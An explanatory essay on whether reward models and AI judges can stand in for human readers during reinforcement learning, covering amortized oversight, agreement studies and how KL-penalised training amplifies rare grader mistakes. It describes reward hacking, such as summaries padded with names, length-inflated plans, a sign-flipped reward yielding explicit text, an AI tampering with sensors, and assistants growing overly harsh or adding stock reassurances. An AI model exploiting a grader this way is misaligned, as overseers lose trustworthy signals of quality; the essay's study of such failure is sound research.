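# Whether reward models and AI judges can replace human reading of outputs in AI training

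## The argument that graders carry human judgment to every output

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes a very large number of attempts at its tasks, and each attempt receives a score, a single number that should reflect how good the output was. Researchers call each attempt an episode and the system being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule that turns a prompt or a situation into an output. An algorithm then changes the policy slightly, so that outputs resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely and outputs resembling the low-scoring ones become less likely. This change, called the update, depends only on the score, so if a padded essay and a well-argued one both score 0.9, training reinforces the padding as much as the argument.

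A short program can score chess or arithmetic, but no such program can tell whether a summary is good or advice is sound, so developers use a grader, an automatic scorer that carries human judgment. Some graders are reward models, neural networks trained on human comparisons of outputs to predict which one people would prefer. Others are AI judges, language models that score outputs against written instructions, often a list of criteria called a rubric. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that must repair harm, describes picking the best repair plan with either a language model that has a rubric or a reward model trained on people's choices between plans.

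In an invented example, a news site trains a model to summarise its articles. The grader was trained on human comparisons in which people usually preferred the summary with more of the article's names and figures. After long training, the model writes summaries that list every name and figure three times and contain no verbs. Any subscriber would reject them on sight, but the grader scores them near the top. Similar cases have occurred in practice.

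### Extreme solutions, and who would see them

The general worry behind such cases is edge instantiation. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment theory, defines this as the hypothesis that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring way to meet the goal is an extreme one that people would call a bizarre instance of the goal or no instance at all. For example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because the goal as stated counted 4,000 buckets of water as better than four. If the machine is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helper machines to do the carrying. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximising some variables tends to drive unconstrained variables to extreme values. In the summariser's case, the grader rewarded names and figures but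 did not penalise repetition or missing grammar. The article treats the problem as much less severe for limited systems than for very advanced ones, and the hypothesis also assumes that human values are too complex for anyone to specify in full.

A sceptic could reply that subtle failures are the ones to fear, and that bizarre ones should be the easiest to train away. The stranger a solution is, the more likely somebody is to notice it and mark it down. An editor would catch the summariser without verbs on the first morning.

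But the editor has to read the text, and hardly anyone reads the outputs during reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The best measure of its work might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in training language models on human choices, in which models learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training used about 2 million continuations, and 5,000 human judgments were enough. Each judgment compared four continuations, so people read about 20,000, or one for every hundred used in training. In one version of the experiment, all 20,000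 came from the model before training, so the labellers read none of the 2 million.

### The reply in four premises

Defenders of amortized oversight accept such numbers but deny that they matter much. Amortized oversight means collecting human judgments once, fitting a grader to them, and reusing the grader on every episode. They argue that people don't need to read every output if a grader that judges as people do scores every output.

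The idea is older than language-model training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed training a model to predict the reward and using it to estimate the payoff of unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for the lower confidence of those estimates. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested a more ambitious version, in which machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build the result into a more intelligent machine as its values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine of this kind would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces, an argument he returned to in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard thought this absurd. He replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognisers that were more accurate than people and would not be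 fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* he added that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

Set out in steps, and restricted to conspicuous defects (faults that an ordinary attentive reader would recognise on seeing the output), the reply runs as follows:

1. A human who read the output would recognise the defect.
2. On ordinary outputs, the grader gives the verdict that the human would give.
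3. On the outputs that training produces, the grader still gives that verdict.
4. A low score removes the behaviour.

If all four premises hold, training eliminates conspicuous defects even though nobody reads the episodes in which they occur. Premises (1), (3) and (4) are enough for that conclusion, but (2) is the usual reason for believing (3). Developers can test a grader on ordinary outputs before training starts, and they infer from the result that it will keep judging well.

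Premise (1) is close to true by the definition of a conspicuous defect, though it depends partly on the word "attentive". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human evaluators make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and that a model trained on approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Something like this happened in the 2019 experiments, where a summariser trained on 60,000 human comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but the researchers found that the reference summaries caught the overall message better.

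OpenAI's account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), offers two explanations for the copying. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the labellers had been instructed to look for accuracy. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries, and found 29 and 26 of them accurate, respectively. Labellers also wanted to work fast, and picking whichever summary copied was fast. On either explanation, the grader passed on what the labellers rewarded. Fitting the grader more closely to the labels would not have closed the gap between hurried and considered judgments.

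Premise (4) can fail because of a software bug. In another run from the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured low-rated text. The bug also reversed the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting model, so the output stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else. Such a bug is easy to fix once someone sees it. A less obvious limit on premise (4) is that a score can affect only behaviour that occurs during training.

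Premise (2) is the easiest to check. A developer sets aside some human comparisons, trains the reward model on the rest, and counts how often the model picks the output that people picked in the held-out comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, suggests that even 50 to 200 such examples are useful.

Critics of amortized oversight object to premise (3). The set-aside comparisons come from the same pool as the grader's training comparisons, but training the policy moves its outputs away from that pool and towards whatever the grader scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. For example, a pool of ordinary summaries contains none that repeat every name three times. A grader could therefore agree with people on 95% of the set-aside pairs whether it would score such a summary at the top of the scale or at the bottom.

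The 2019 results only partly support the critics here. In the story task, a grader fitted only to the starting model's output was enough to train a policy whose cheerful continuations people preferred to the starting model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86%. The same approach worked less well for summaries. With the number of labels fixed at 60,000, people preferred the policy whose labellers had kept rating fresh output to the one whose labellers had seen only the starting model's, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. The researchers warned that differences between training runs could explain some gaps of this sort. Still, premise (3) seems to hold only for some tasks and some amounts of training, and evidence for premise (2) does little to show where premise (3) stops holding.

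### The dispute over generated faces

The disagreement about premise (3) surfaced in 2022, when Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* disputed Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. His examples remove one component from a description of what people want. Without boredom, for instance, the best future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces could be called fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose does not look like a face, yet systems that learn faces from data do not forget noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated people were blatantly misshapen. A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a system that learned values from examples should not make that kind of mistake. Grace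 thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it would plausibly carry them out better than she does.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that the faces show only that AI can produce more samples of something it has seen many times. Doing better than any existing example requires another method, and the obvious one is to optimise against a discriminator, a network that scores how face-like an image is. This fails with current discriminators because the image they score highest is not a face.

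Jenner and Treutlein also separated two meanings of a "small" error. In the first, a proxy for human values is never off by more than some amount ε on any outcome. Picking the outcome that the proxy ranks highest then loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can overrate its winner by ε and underrate the true best by ε. Such errors are harmless when ε is small. They expected the second kind, where the error is small only when averaged over ordinary cases. Such a proxy is nearly perfect on simple cases that people understand but completely wrong on a few others, such as one where an AI has tampered with the sensors people use to check its work.

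Defenders of Grace's analogy replied that nobody makes faces by maximising a face score. A generator samples from a learned distribution of realistic pictures, and even the most probable face looks ordinary. One defender took her claim to be only that learned models of complicated things do not leave out important parts, and the record of machine learning supports that however a discriminator performs under attack. The critics accepted the description of generators but thought it was why the comparison failed. Someone who wants an excellent essay, rather than the most typical one, needs a judge that stays reliable while a writer works hard to score well.

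The critics' comparison is closer for language models in reinforcement learning, because the grader plays the discriminator's role and each update raises the policy's expected score. Grace's faces are good evidence for premise (2), which people had more reason to doubt in 2008 than they do now, but they do little to support premise (3). Her side is still partly right, because developers commonly penalise the policy for moving far from its starting model, as the 2019 researchers did, and this brings it part of the way back towards a system that draws typical samples. How much the penalty improves safety and reduces quality depends on how far developers let the policy move.

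### The two jobs of a human reader

All four premises concern verdicts, but a person who reads outputs during training does more than give verdicts. The reader scores outputs by known standards, such as length, accuracy and tone, and also notices faults that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, an editor would notice that a summary had no verbs, even though style guides don't require them. A substitute may be able to score outputs without being able to notice such faults. A reward model that returns one number can't indicate that an output is strange in a new way, and an AI judge with a fixed rubric scores only the criteria in the rubric.

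Some evidence suggests that the second job is real. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who were building automatic checks for the outputs of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria as they continued. The researchers called this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found it among domain experts and lay users, but its interpretation was more tentative. Some of the participants' earlier themes disappeared once they saw concrete outputs, so they may have been fitting their criteria to those few examples. Neither study involved reinforcement learning, but they give a reason to doubt that a rubric written before training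 covers the faults that will appear during training.

People who fit graders have tended to see the same phenomenon as a nuisance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on a later summarisation project, raises a concern about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labellers' standards. The project repeated a fixed type of comparison in most batches to detect it. That is sensible for the first job, because shifting standards make the labels inconsistent, but some of the shift may be valuable for the second.

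Hibbard's confidence about the smiley-faces runs into the same difficulty. A network can learn to tell them from human faces, but only once someone has thought of them and supplied the examples. In the run with the reversed reward, careful scoring could not help, because every low mark made the behaviour more likely. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem when it had finished. OpenAI's suggested remedy served the second job. It was a version of the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, and would have let any labeller stop the training.

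## How human judgment gets into a grader, and how much of it arrives

Whether premise (2) holds depends on how much human judgment gets into the grader. In both reward models and AI judges, human decisions enter at only a few points, and the grader's earlier training on text supplies the rest.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers start with pairs of outputs. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers gathered pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked labellers which one in each pair was better. They published 64,832 of these choices.

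A choice records which summary won but not by how much, so developers need a formula that turns wins into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

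Suppose the network scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31.

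Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Each vote for A widens the gap between the two scores, while each vote for B narrows it almost three times as strongly, because the network had given that choice a low probability. If 73 out of 100 labellers pick A, these effects cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

This formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The summarisation researchers set it by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. For the same reason, a single comparison can't record that both outputs are bad. If one summary is useless and the other slightly less so, the better one gets the same credit as an excellent summary that beats a good one. Its score comes down only if similar summaries lose other comparisons.

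Once the fitting is done, the network can score every summary the policy writes without a labeller.

### A thousandfold saving

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how much labour this can save. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score directly. Contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

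They also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Without such a cap, unanimous choices would keep widening the gap between two clips' scores. They trained the reward model and the policy together and sent the contractors new clips throughout, because labels collected only at the start gave poor results.

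With 700 choices per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 choices each, and the agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell short on others. Each choice compared two 25-step clips, so people saw 275,000 of the 50 million time steps in an Atari run, or about half of one percent. The paper puts feedback at less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the overall saving at a factor of roughly 1,000. It estimates that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, so reducing the number of labels further would have saved little.

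The method also worked for behaviour that nobody had a formula for. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect.

These results are good evidence for amortized oversight, but they also show how little information each judgment provides. The contractors had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip, so a fault that takes a minute to appear could not affect a label. The agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level of the game Q*bert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of it were too confusing to judge. In another task, the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The robot trained on their choices did better than one trained on labels computed from the true reward, so some of the useful human judgment came from whoever wrote the instructions.

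A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, so all 64,832 published choices come to at most about 8 kilobytes, or roughly three pages of plain text. The choices don't record the labellers' reasons, so rejecting a summary for naming the wrong person leaves the same record as rejecting it for being dull. The reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many choices. Its earlier language training helps, since the researchers built it from a model that could already summarise. If longer summaries tend to win, the reward model can easily learn to favour length, even if the labellers chose them for other reasons.

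### What an AI judge takes from people

An AI judge can do without human choices between answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set the pattern in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless as well as helpful without collecting human labels on harm. They started with a helpful model, which answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to written principles. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it write two answers to each prompt. They then asked a separate language model which answer was better according to one of the principles.

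This separate model was typically a pretrained one, which had learned only to predict text. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the model's probabilities for the two answers as the label, for example 80% for A and 20% for B. They collected 182,831 comparisons about harm in this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then fitted a reward model to the mixture and used that model to train the assistant as usual.

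The direct human contribution to the harm labels was 16 principles and a few worked examples of the labelling task. The researchers admitted choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought such a short text deserved careful study. Most of the judgment came from the pretraining text. The model's use of words like "polite" and "ethical" depended on how a great many people had used them in writing, and hardly any of those people were assessing an AI system's answers.

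Human readers came back into the process when something went wrong. Assistants trained for too long became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances to most of their replies. Somebody had to read the replies to notice these problems. The researchers then rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with AI labels on harm to be less harmful than one trained with human labels on harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels. The workers who provided the older human labels had just picked the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive. The human-trained assistant was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned, so it is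 hard to say how much of the gap came from the AI labels themselves.

By 2025, developers were writing a separate rubric for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) both describe using rubrics in training, especially for tasks where no program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have an AI judge decide whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In a second version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark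 from 1 to 10.

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in this work, usually from a reference answer. On a test built from medical conversations, policies trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9%, and policies trained with human-written ones scored 34.8%. When the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. A policy trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. Human knowledge therefore seems to have helped, but it made little difference whether it came as a rubric or as a reference answer. However, the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies, so the scores may partly reflect its quirks.

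In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without human supervision during training. Language models extracted the research goals and grading rubrics from published papers. The grader was a copy of the starting model that stayed fixed during training, and it checked each plan against the rubric and seven general guidelines. Human judgment came mainly from the scientists who wrote the papers, who did not know their work would be used for grading. Experts took part only at the end, in a 225-hour study in which they approved 84% of the rubric items and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals.

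The researchers accepted that the grader's scores would be imperfect and asked only that they be "directionally correct for training". This is close to premise (3), and early experiments showed one way it could fail. Plans became much longer during training, because a longer plan is likely to cover more rubric items and AI judges tend to favour length. The researchers responded by strictly limiting plan length.

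Rubrics can come from sources even further from a human grader. The survey describes a system called QuRL that derives them from material on the web. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) instead involve subject-matter experts. But many judges now score tasks for which they have received no human verdicts. Developers have to check whether such a judge is accurate, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

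### Agreement on ordinary outputs

For reward models, premise (2) has fairly good support. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the largest reward model tested on news had 6.7 billion parameters and had learned only from Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries. Two labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. The researchers also altered correct summaries by swapping who did what to whom, and the reward model scored the correct version higher in 97.2% of cases.

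The reward model was worse than people at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the two versions. Over all the edits, the reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, those figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. This gap is not visible in the overall figures because the reward model did as well as people on edits that added text.

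The researchers also tested the reward models on deliberately poor summaries. One test compared a post's title with the same title written twice, which any attentive reader would find odd. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher in only 58.4% of cases, close to chance, while a smaller model did so in 84.6%. The larger model did better when "What should I do?" was added to the end of a good summary. It scored the original higher in 74.5% of cases, and the smaller model did so in only 34.3%. Larger graders are more accurate on average, but they don't handle every strange output better.

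Recent studies of AI judges usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 AI responses for violations of rubric items, and an AI judge checked the same responses. The judge and the people agreed 86.7% of the time. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.71.

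Other studies follow a similar design. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals to write tasks and rubrics, then compared three AI judges with two experts on 101 of the tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) looked for AI judges whose agreement with people fell within one standard deviation of the human average. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate training to compare pairs of AI-written research reports.

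| Study | What they judged | AI judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (reward model) | Pairs of news summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers | kappa 0.54 to 0.61 | kappa 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violations of a rubric | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Judge's Verdict* (human-like judges only) | Accuracy of answers | kappa 0.78 to 0.82 | kappa 0.80 |
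| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of research reports | 68% | 58% |

These figures suggest that a good AI judge agrees with a person about as often as another person would. Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. The range for *Judge's Verdict* includes only judges that had passed its test for human-likeness, so it had to lie close to the human figure. The 68% in *The Alien Space of Science* comes from only ten pairs of reports, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from 54% to 80%. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that agreement varies with the task and with the raters' expertise. It describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that matched a human panel only weakly.

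Agreement between humans can also be an easy standard for an AI judge to meet. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI output on business decisions, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The AI judge's ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' average. But averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a typical expert would probably also match the average better than they match a colleague. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert.

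An agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters a lot in training. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on answers to legal questions, and gave both the official answer. They agreed on 88.3% of cases. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. People rejected about 1.4% of the answers that the judge accepted.

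*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite when judges assessed whether 50 medical answers from an AI expressed a suitable amount of uncertainty. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The judge based on GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one. Adding more judges did not help in this sample because they all erred toward leniency. A lenient judge rewards bad answers, so training makes them more common, whereas a strict judge mostly withholds reward from good answers, which slows learning.

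### What a fixed test set can't show

Agreement on a test set shows that the grader could serve as an additional labeller on outputs like those in the set. Rare outputs hardly affect the agreement rate. Suppose a defect occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary outputs. A test set of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and if it contains one, a wrong verdict lowers agreement by a tenth of a percentage point. If training later makes the defect appear in half of the policy's outputs, the same mistake will affect half of the scores.

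Equal agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. People's mistakes are partly random, so combining several people's judgments of the same output cancels some of them out. In the Reddit part of the summarisation project, researchers agreed about equally often with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model (78.0%) and a single labeller (77.7%), but more often with several labellers combined (84.4%). A frozen grader repeats its mistakes on the same kind of output, as the reward model did with shortened summaries, so running it again doesn't help.

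A better test would use outputs from the policy after training, and the same project ran one on a small scale. The reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs written by the model before reinforcement learning, and on 62.3% of pairs written by the trained policy. The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so the drop may not mean that premise (3) fails. The trained policy's summaries may have been harder to tell apart. At this amount of training, the reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as another labeller did, which supports the defenders of amortized oversight. In the project's other experiments, though, harder training against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

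For AI judges, some evidence suggests that agreement can fall even without training against them. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) selected 45 written solutions to German law exams. People had written 15 alone and 15 with AI help, and AI systems had written the other 15. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from, and an AI judge used the same rubric. Human grading of law exams is known to vary widely. In an earlier German study that the paper cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

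By that standard the judge did well. Its grades correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and on average it was neither stricter nor more lenient than they were. But the correlation was lower on AI-written solutions, at 0.64. To test whether the judge could replace a reviewer, the researchers counted how many of the five reviewers it matched or beat at predicting the grade given by the person who had set the task. It matched or beat three on human-written solutions but none on AI-written ones. All six judges the researchers tried did worse on this test when the solutions were AI-written.

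These figures are very uncertain because there were only five reviewers and so few solutions, and Nagl and colleagues do not treat even the good result on human-written solutions as established. Still, the judges had more trouble assessing AI-written solutions, including on the basic question of whether the legal result was correct, which goes against the common worry that AI judges simply favour AI writing. A grader used in reinforcement learning scores almost only AI-written outputs, so a test set of mostly human writing could overstate how well it will do.

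Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested directly whether a grader's agreement with an expert before training predicts how well it stays reliable during training. They trained a small model to write short stories, with a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for the human expert. The graders learned the expert's standards from rubrics, examples of its gradings, or further training on many gradings. Ye and Benton measured agreement by whether the grader and the expert preferred the same stories among those written for the same prompt.

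Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better stories, but initial agreement was a less reliable guide across different kinds of grader. Some graders that relied on a handful of examples also agreed well with the expert, but training against them began to make the stories worse sooner than training against rubrics did. Graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed sooner than graders trained on its full written assessments, which included the reasons.

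## Why optimization finds a grader's mistakes

A grader's mistakes on rare outputs hardly affect its agreement rate, but training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the grader scores highly by mistake. A rare mistake that raises a score can therefore do more damage than a common mistake that lowers one.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on whether developers can make neural networks reliable, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. But the boundary it had learned was a stretched sphere, which along most of its axes passed inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres. Ten million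 random draws missed all of these points, but a search aimed at errors would not have to find them by chance. The essay concludes that a function can be right about nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

### How training reweights outputs

To penalise a policy for moving away from its starting model, developers measure the move by KL divergence. For a given prompt, let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model writes output y, and π(y) the probability that the policy writes it. Then

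KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π0(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave once in a thousand attempts has moved ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats.

Training then tries to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β makes departures more expensive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that achieves the maximum:

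π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the grader's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* maximizes the training objective by solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is highest when π equals π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions.

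Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an update on evidence. The starting model supplies the initial odds, and each point of score multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β). With a large β, the policy stays close to the starting model. With no penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring output, which they point out would happen even with a perfect grader. With an imperfect grader, that output may be one that was scored too high by mistake.

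Suppose a class of bad outputs, such as the summaries without verbs, makes up 1 in 100,000 of the starting model's outputs. The grader correctly gives all other outputs the same score, but wrongly scores the bad class 3 points higher. It scores 99.999% of the starting model's outputs correctly, so an ordinary test set would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(6), or about 403, which brings bad outputs to 0.4% of the policy's outputs. At β = 0.3, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the share is 18%. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 3.3 million and the share is 97%.

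The change is abrupt because the distance the model must move and the score it gains are nearly fixed. To produce only bad outputs, the model must move ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, and it gains 3 points, so bad outputs dominate once β falls below about 0.26. Rarity gives surprisingly little protection. If bad outputs were another 100,000 times rarer, at 1 in 10 billion, the threshold would fall only to 0.13.

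The same growth makes the defect easier for a person to find. Someone who read 100 random outputs before training would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a bad one. After training at β = 0.5, the chance would be about 33%, and at β = 0.3 they would almost certainly see one.

A grader's mistake becomes dangerous when it scores bad outputs above the good outputs that training could reach instead. The example is harsh in that no good output can match the score of a bad one. Suppose instead that good outputs differ in quality, and that their scores are accurate and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The bad class still scores 3 points above the average. About 1 in 740 good outputs then scores at least as high, and the share of bad outputs never exceeds 0.09% at any β. If the grader overrated the bad class by 6 points instead of 3, its share would peak at 99.8%.

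### Picking the best of n

A grader can also improve outputs without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the original example, the developer keeps a bad output whenever at least one of the n outputs is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99999ⁿ. That is 0.016% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score, so the good outputs in the comparison below must differ very slightly in score.

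| Method | KL divergence from the starting model | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised training, β = 0.5 | 0.02 nats | 0.4% |
| Penalised training, β = 0.3 | 1.6 nats | 18% |
| Penalised training, β = 0.2 | 11.0 nats | 97% |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.016% |
| Best of 100,000 | 10.5 nats | 63% |

Penalised training at β = 0.3 and best-of-16 sampling move about the same distance, yet penalised training produces bad outputs more than a thousand times as often. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so overrating the bad class by 300 points instead of 3 would make no difference. Most of the distance it moves comes from preferring slightly better good outputs to slightly worse ones. Penalised training responds to the size of the score, so a large overrating pushes it directly towards the bad outputs.

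These rows describe the ideal endpoint of training, which real training may not reach. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

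### Mistakes that lower the score

Training doesn't amplify the opposite error, where the grader scores good outputs too low. If it scores a class of good outputs 3 points too low, the formula multiplies their odds by exp(−3/β), and they nearly disappear. Losing them barely matters if they were only 1 in 100,000 outputs. It matters more if they included the best ones, but training still moves the policy towards outputs that the grader scores correctly.

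This asymmetry favours strict graders over lenient ones only if the strictness is selective, since taking 3 points off every output leaves the differences between scores unchanged. A grader that underrates everything except one class of bad outputs has, in effect, overrated that class.

### Low test error and high regret

Regret is how much true quality a policy gives up compared with the best available policy. A low average error on test outputs doesn't by itself keep regret low. In the worked example, the grader is wrong by 3 points on 1 in 100,000 of the starting model's outputs, so its average error is 0.00003 points. After training at β = 0.2, those bad outputs are about 97,000 times as common, and the average error on the policy's outputs is 2.9 points.

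In general, if training makes no output more than C times as common as before, the average size of the grader's error grows by at most a factor of C. If that average was ε before training, optimizing against the grader yields a policy whose true quality is at most 2Cε below that of the best policy under the same limit. This is the averaged version of Jenner and Treutlein's 2ε bound for errors that are small everywhere. It gives defenders of amortized oversight a guarantee that, for any fixed starting model and any fixed C, a low enough test error ensures low regret.

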